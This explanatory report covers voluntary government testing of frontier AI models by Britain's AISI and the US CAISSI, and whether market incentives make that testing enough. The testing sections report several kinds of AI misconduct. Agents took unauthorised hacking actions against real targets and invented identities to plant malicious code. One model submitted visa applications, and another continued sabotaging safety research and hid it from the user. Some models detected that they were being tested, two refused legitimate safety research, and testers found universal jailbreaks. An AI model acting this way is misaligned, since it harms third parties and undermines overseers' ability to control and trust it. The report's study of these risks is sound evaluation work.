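# Voluntary testing of AI models by government institutes before release, and whether commercial incentives make it enough

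## What voluntary pre-release testing is and where it came from

In voluntary pre-release testing, a company that has built an AI model lets a government body examine it before customers or the public can use it. The chief testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which took that name in autumn 2026. They test frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No law in either country requires a developer to submit a model, and neither body can forbid a release.

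AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its testing methods in early 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Automated question sets give a broad but shallow first measure of what a model can do. In red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model, looking for dangerous abilities and trying to break its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Uplift studies compare what an attacker could do with the model to what the same person could do with existing tools such as internet search. Agent tests give the model tools, such as a web browser, and measure what it can do with little human direction. AISI lacked the capacity to test every model, so it chose among them by estimated risk, considering the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be.

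### How it differs from other checks

Developers also test their own models, and they have an advantage over AISI, whose researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), makes the case for governments to test too. It argues that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The department also argued that a government could test free of commercial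 pressure and run tests that a company cannot, since judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme may take secret knowledge.

This independence is limited because the institute needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the then technology secretary described the institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with the companies (Kyle, 2025).

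Private evaluators, including non-profits such as METR and companies such as Scale AI, often work alongside the institutes. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a test it had developed with the US centre, containing 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy from them had to remain the government's job. A private evaluator can therefore supply and run a test, but it has no public authority or access to state secrets of its own.

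The institutes lack a regulator's power to block a product. A medicines regulator can refuse to license a drug, and the maker may not sell it without a licence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the car industry, where the US road safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The AI Safety Institute does nothing of this kind. In 2024 it described itself as "a secondary check" and disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions. It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. When its testers find a fault, the developer may repair it, postpone the release or release the model anyway.

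### Which harms the institutes test for

Both institutes test whether a model can help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. AISI's hacking tests include a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled person about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster, The New York Times reported. In an early test with 101 microbiology questions, AISI found that models' accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

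AISI also studies loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. DSIT said it would matter whether a system could deceive human operators, copy itself without help, and adapt to attempts to intervene. Related research examines whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

The American list is shorter and does not mention loss of control. On its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), commits to addressing "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for loss of control, but the centre has made no public commitment on it comparable to AISI's. The page also lists searching rival countries' AI systems for hidden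 backdoors and foreign influence, a task with no close British counterpart.

Both institutes mostly leave out bias, discrimination and freedom of speech, so a model could pass every test at either one and still treat job applicants unfairly. AISI has kept an interest in persuasion, and in 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

### From Bletchley to the first American agreements

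In 2023, before Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at 10 Downing Street. Sunak later told The New York Times that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce when he announced the institute on 26 October. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) presented the institute as a more permanent form of the taskforce.

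The UK launched the institute a week later at a summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, world leaders and developers agreed to collaborate on safety testing, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as Britain's contribution to that agreement. According to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*, governments would work with the companies to test models before and after deployment, and would share results with other countries where relevant.

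The AI Safety Institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Because this was a mission to inform, the institute could fulfil it completely by warning ministers about a dangerous model, even if the model then went on sale. DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe, though its findings should help governments and companies make better decisions. By its third progress report, the institute had begun testing models before deployment.

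The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in the same year. His administration placed it in NIST, an agency that had long worked on measurement and standards but did not regulate AI. The institute first gained formal access to unreleased models on 29 August 2024, when it announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memorandums were not legally binding.

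The companies signed the first agreements when California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The timing does not prove that they signed to head off the law. But developers had reason to expect legal requirements at the time, so the agreements may not show what firms do when left alone.

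Other governments followed. By 2026 Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore all had similar institutes.

### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

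The record only partly supports him. Weapons and hacking had been on the agenda from the beginning, but the 2023 founding paper also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, and the institute had tested for them. In one test, researchers asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. After the renaming, other programmes in Kyle's department were responsible for bias, while loss of control remained within the institute's scope. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

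The American change of June 2025 went further. The AI Safety Institute, whose task had been to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government, according to the task list reproduced by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The small office now examines American developers' models and also defends those companies' interests abroad. It kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for national security risks. It also took on comparing American systems with those of adversaries, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to secure American dominance of international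 standards.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", signed an executive order requiring the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). CAISI became CAISSI, a change that had nothing to do with testing. Its published tasks match those of June 2025 almost word for word once "SI" replaces "AI". The main difference is that they no longer mention NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

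The US government asked more of developers over the same year. The centre reached further agreements in May. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

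The prime minister broke up Britain's science and technology department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI. The institute kept its 2025 name and now gives its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its purpose is still to inform, though the wording is drier than in 2023.

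### What "enough" could mean

Whether all this is enough is really four questions, and they call for different evidence.

- Do the tests find the dangers? Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a determined user later discovers, or the model may behave differently under test.
- Can the institutes carry the tests out? They need skilled staff, computing power and time with the model, and the freedom to report bad news.
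- Do developers submit their models and act on what the testers find?
- Do developers' interests lead them to do so? Customers, reputation and the fear of regulation may favour testing, while cost, delay and the prospect of a rival releasing first count against it.

Voluntary testing does little good unless developers submit their models and the tests detect the dangers. Whether commercial interests will keep developers cooperating is more a question about the future than the present. Every developer might cooperate this year and stop next year because cooperating has become expensive, and nobody could predict that from a good record so far.

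Voluntary testing can be "enough" in two senses. It is enough in the comparative sense if it makes the public as safe as a legal duty to test would. The fair comparison is with a law as it would work in practice, including the delay in passing it and the loopholes and outdated clauses that laws acquire. Voluntary testing is enough in the absolute sense only if it brings the danger below some acceptable level, regardless of what a law might have achieved.

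The same fact can count differently depending on whether voluntary testing is judged in absolute terms or against a legal requirement. If the best available tests cannot detect some dangerous ability, that counts against voluntary testing in absolute terms, but not in comparison with a law requiring the same tests. If a developer releases a dangerous model without submitting it, that can count against voluntary testing in both senses, since a legal duty might have prevented the release. A shortage of staff or money at the institutes is harder to classify. A statute can give testers the power to demand information, but Parliament or Congress must still approve the funding, and could do so without making testing compulsory.

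The absolute sense also requires someone to say how much risk is acceptable, and the institutes have not taken on that task. AISI wrote in 2024 that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice" and that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. A clean result therefore means that its testers did not find the particular dangers they looked for, with the methods and time they had.

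## How a model reaches government testers and what they do with it

### The standing agreements

An institute usually makes a standing agreement with a developer before it tests any particular model, and the developer is free to refuse. AISI was already working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when it announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026.

On the same day, the US centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and carry out related research. The two sides share information, and any changes a developer makes as a result are "voluntary product improvements". The government also wants to use the agreements to track what AI can do and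 how American developers compare with foreign ones.

NIST also renegotiated its older partnerships, which CIO Dive identified as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST's stated priorities had changed since August 2024, when it announced joint research on safety risks and cooperation with Britain's institute. In its May 2026 announcement, it described the purpose as national security testing and did not mention Britain. The two institutes still work together, though, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of a model called Kimi K3.

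By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites AISI's record of assessing 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because NIST did not say how many of the US evaluations took place before release, and one model can go through several evaluations.

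The American agreements also provide for testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes and which brings together national security experts from several agencies. NIST currently says that the centre leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies therefore probably lead the classified tests, but NIST doesn't describe those tests or their results.

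### Notice of a release and the version handed over

The developer decides when to tell an institute about a coming model. AISI then decides whether to test it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that the institute has given priority to models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. AISI gives the company and the testing exercise separate code names to keep the release secret, and only staff named on a list can see the sensitive details.

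Because the release may be close, AISI prepares as much as possible before the model arrives. Its researchers write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the format of the results, and they draft the report. Research directors and outside advisers have time to comment on the plan. Planning the tests in advance, known as preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to choose a convenient measure after seeing the results. The testers leave the exact prompts and tool settings open because they can only tune them once they have the model.

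The institute may receive a snapshot, a copy of the model at one point in its development. If the developer continues training, the released model can behave differently from the one tested. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final version. This would give testers more time, but in 2024 AISI did not yet know how to define "similar enough" or check whether a proxy met that standard.

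### What the testers can see

In a RUSI paper on private evaluators, Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal signals. White-box access includes the training data, the design and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The same terms fit government testers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes a form of grey-box access.

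In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unfinished versions of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. Testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI turned off individual protections on request, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could examine one layer at a time.

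Anthropic provided versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers at both institutes could see the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the scores Anthropic's filters produced. Neither company mentioned sharing weights or training data. They also didn't mention fine-tuning (training the model further), which AISI had listed in 2024 among the kinds of access it needed.

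Testers want a model without safeguards because its refusals can hide its abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers cannot tell whether it could give correct instructions to a user who later gets around the refusal. NIST reported that developers frequently give the US centre models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Access to a model's reasoning varies by company. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, its researchers could read everything that three Anthropic models wrote while working towards an answer, but they did not have this access for OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Testers who cannot see the reasoning have to judge the model by what it says and does.

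Testing a model without its safeguards is also more dangerous. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in versions that neither company sells. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to win over the person in charge, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some of its outside hacking tests and tightened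 its controls.

### How long the tests take

In 2024 AISI was trying out a system of three tiers, in which a worrying or surprising result leads to a slower and more thorough test. The first tier consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. In the second, testers spend another one to two weeks adapting their methods to the model by hand and developing new attacks. The third can take several weeks and involves full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with a study of how much the model helps people. AISI called this system an ideal it had not yet reached.

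Completing all three tiers could easily take longer than the 30 days that the US order of June 2026 encourages developers to allow. The developer sets the release date, and no rule requires it to wait if the first results show a need for deeper investigation. AISI has said that it needs enough time to check its findings and report them before release.

### How the testers build and score a test

A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets software tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not. AISI repeats the challenge several times and calculates how often the model succeeds.

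Open-ended questions about biology or chemistry take more work to score. Experts list what a correct answer must contain, and another AI model marks the answers against that list. AISI calibrates this marker with scores from human experts. AISI also gives the same tasks to people or other models for comparison.

The score also depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the best performance from a model. They may rewrite the prompts, add tools or let the model work for longer. AISI uses one set of tasks to find the best methods and another for the final score, to avoid overestimating the model's abilities.

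A safeguard test begins with requests that the model should refuse. Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards for many requests. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI supplied a set of malicious hacking requests. AISI's experts found one jailbreak that produced forbidden content for all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several exchanges.

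A jailbreak that unlocks many requests may still be too difficult for most criminals or may attract attention, so testers also consider the skill it requires and whether the developer would notice. By the end of AISI's work on GPT-5 in 2025, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring. According to OpenAI, AISI thought these warnings would probably expose a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. OpenAI had considerable influence over these tests because its policies defined what counted as biological misuse.

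A conduct test examines how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something wrong. Souly and colleagues placed models in a simulated AI company and gave them research tasks. In one kind of task, the model must produce training data that will make it less inclined to preserve itself, and it could sabotage the work by doing it badly. A second AI model plays the user and invents the output of the software tools. If the tested model refuses or suspects a test, the second model can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again.

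To score the test, another AI model looks for signs of sabotage, and people review the cases it flags. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, and every flagged case they checked was a false alarm. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate.

AISI later expanded the test to 297 scenarios and used it on Claude Mythos Preview before release. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which AISI published in April 2026, again reported no spontaneous sabotage. AISI had also added a second test, in which the model takes over a task that another AI system has already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. In 65% of the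 cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its reports to the user concealed what its reasoning revealed. AISI could not explain this. It also advised caution about all these results, partly because the models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and six days later AISI published its results on the model's hacking abilities in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI did not say when it had received the model or whether Anthropic had turned off any safeguards.

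The first of the evaluation's two parts used capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI averaged the results over five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More tokens give a model more opportunity to work on a problem.

Each of these challenges tests a particular skill, while a real attack combines many. For the second part, AISI used The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts by gathering information about the network and must end up in complete control of it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

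The new model's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed, so most of the new model's lead came from the attempts it finished. Counting steps gives AISI some warning before a model succeeds. If AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, although it usually got about halfway.

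Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part of the network that contains ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The simulations were easier than many real networks because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But the model's performance was still improving with more tokens when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve its results.

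The results were out of date within about a month. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

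### Who learns the results

The developer may hear about problems before testing ends. During the 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI and company staff met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, and AISI tested them again. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its government testers during critical periods.

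AISI does not tell developers everything about its methods. It wants them to promise not to record what its testers type, because a company that had the questions could train its next model to answer them well. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

AISI publishes reports on some of the models it tests, including unfavourable results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations than the company's earlier models. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI also combines results from many models in its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025. Developers publish their own accounts in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks.

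In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, ABC News reported. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### What the institutes cannot do

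Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model. According to Ticong, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested the model's predecessor. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in the British government and at AISI, which had no legal means of obtaining the model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

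An institute that receives a model cannot stop its release or compel the developer to fix any problems the tests find. It can explain them to the company, warn ministers and publish its findings. AISI has said that the science of testing is too immature for it to certify a model as safe, so a developer cannot present a completed test as official approval.

Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it as any customer could, with its safeguards on unless the developer agrees to remove them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to examine. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and the US centre could assess it without a standing agreement. Government testers may therefore find it easier to look inside a Chinese model than an American one, though only after its public release.

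## The case that voluntary testing and market pressure are enough

Some politicians and developers think the institutes don't need the power to demand access to models for testing. They expect developers to agree to testing because releasing a dangerous model would hurt their business, and they think a legal requirement would have drawbacks.

The Trump administration holds this view most openly. On 29 September 2026 the president promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). After meeting the heads of leading AI companies that day, he told reporters that they "understand that they have to self-police". He said they would also be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). MeriTalk reported from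 an international summit in New Delhi that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, favours regulating AI sector by sector. The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

Developers have also resisted firmer arrangements. The consultancy EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of its June 2026 order after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. The order Trump signed gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

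In Britain, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in early December 2026. He warned that a law made by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The science minister has also suggested that Britain could keep relying on voluntary agreements, MLex reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*.

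The full argument has five premises, and different people stress different ones:

- A serious accident would cost a developer customers, staff, investors and political goodwill.
- Business buyers want evidence that a model is safe.
- Government testers have expertise and secret knowledge that developers lack.
- Developers are franker with testers they have chosen to work with than with inspectors they must obey.
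- Fixed rules would be out of date within months.

If all of this is true, developers have good reasons to seek testing, and a law would add little except delay and mistrust.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration acted on this view on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both institutes, did not sign. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

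Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
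- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

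None of the four layers requires a company to give a model to the US centre before release. The external auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass the audit if those controls worked as designed. A capability test instead measures how dangerous the model is.

The accord has no legal force and sets out no clear consequences for a company that breaks it, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories promised to carry out its steps whether or not a law required them to, and wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps".

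Trump first spoke of appointing about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The State Department said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and the incident prompted the task force's first action (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

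The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk. One of its working groups deals with the accord, and the defence official Emil Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

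The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has any minimum standards.

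The White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the companies have no deadline for completing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would keep their commitments.

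### What an accident would cost a developer

The events that led to the accord somewhat support the idea that accidents are expensive for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which reports the poll, also describes growing local opposition to the data centres that the companies need. If incidents on this scale can lead chief executives to promise better controls at the White House, a disaster would presumably cost their companies far more.

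OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company must be able to make "very confident safety cases" so that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety".

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objects that competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. A company can lose its customers and its entire market value, but an epidemic started with a model's help could do the public much more harm than that. The company may also escape blame if nobody can trace the attack to its model.

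The political penalty in September was also mild. Trump repeatedly praised the executives and promised not to limit their technology. Companies and their leaders can also seek political goodwill in ways unrelated to safety. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, according to election records cited by The Straits Times.

The public pressure that autumn came mainly from voters and politicians. For the premise to hold, customers, employees and investors would also have to abandon a careless developer, and the polling does not show whether they would.

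### What business buyers want

A company that gives an AI agent access to its files or bank accounts has good reason to care whether the agent will stay within its instructions. The accord's signatories appealed to this interest when they wrote that their controls and audits would give customers and the public confidence that the technology was "operating as intended".

Government tests could help businesses choose between AI models, since few could build attack simulations like AISI's or keep experts on hand to look for ways around a model's safeguards. When AISI publishes comparable results for several models, buyers can take them into account, and a developer that refuses testing may have to explain why. Market pressure could then partly substitute for a legal duty to test.

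But the accord shows only that developers think safety appeals to customers, not that customers have demanded government testing or paid more for a tested model. Customers' interest in safety is also narrower than the public's. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts will care whether the model leaks confidential documents. The firm has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a toxin, one of the main dangers the institutes test for.

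Buyers also need to see the results, but the US centre has stopped publishing some of its safety reports. Neither institute certifies models as safe, so it is harder for buyers to make government testing a simple condition of purchase.

### What government testers can offer

Developers may want government testing because it helps them. A private company cannot simply hire the government's weapons experts or see the classified information they use.

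The British institute, AISI, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They also credit it with attracting leading technical specialists into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Developers can usually deal with a weakness more easily if these specialists find it before release than if criminals find it afterwards.

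All of this is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't favour voluntary over compulsory testing, because the same specialists could run the same tests if the law required them. The argument for leaving the choice to developers works only if they value the help enough to ask for it every time, including when a release is urgent or they expect bad results.

Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release is a problem for this premise, because Anthropic had worked closely with AISI and knew what the institute's testers could contribute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, warn that AISI's way of working is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill.

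### Why cooperation might earn franker access

OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 is the best example of what cooperation can achieve, since the company even turned off protections at the testers' request. A law can require a company to submit a model, but it can't as easily get engineers to volunteer their concerns. If a finding could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers might tell engineers to answer only the questions they have to.

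The White House task force also wants companies to be frank and report hacks and other failures early, but a company that expects punishment has a reason to delay. Yet the task force has paired its request with a warning, so even the administration does not seem to rely entirely on goodwill.

Legal requirements and voluntary cooperation may be compatible. Bank supervisors, for example, have legal powers and still hold confidential discussions with banks. A law could set a minimum level of access to AI models and leave developers free to offer more. Voluntary access also has limits, and in 2025 it apparently did not include model weights or training data.

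Reynolds argues that a testing requirement might lead foreign companies to keep their technology out of Britain. This concern has some force because the United States and China dominate frontier development. British businesses could lose useful products, and AISI could lose contact with the companies that make them. But the argument applies to Britain acting alone, not to a requirement that several countries adopt together, and it has little relevance to the United States, where the leading Western developers are based.

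### How quickly rules would age

Opponents of fixed rules draw some of their best evidence from the pace of AI progress. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI's hacking abilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would double about five times in two years, and a major law can easily take that long to pass and come into force.

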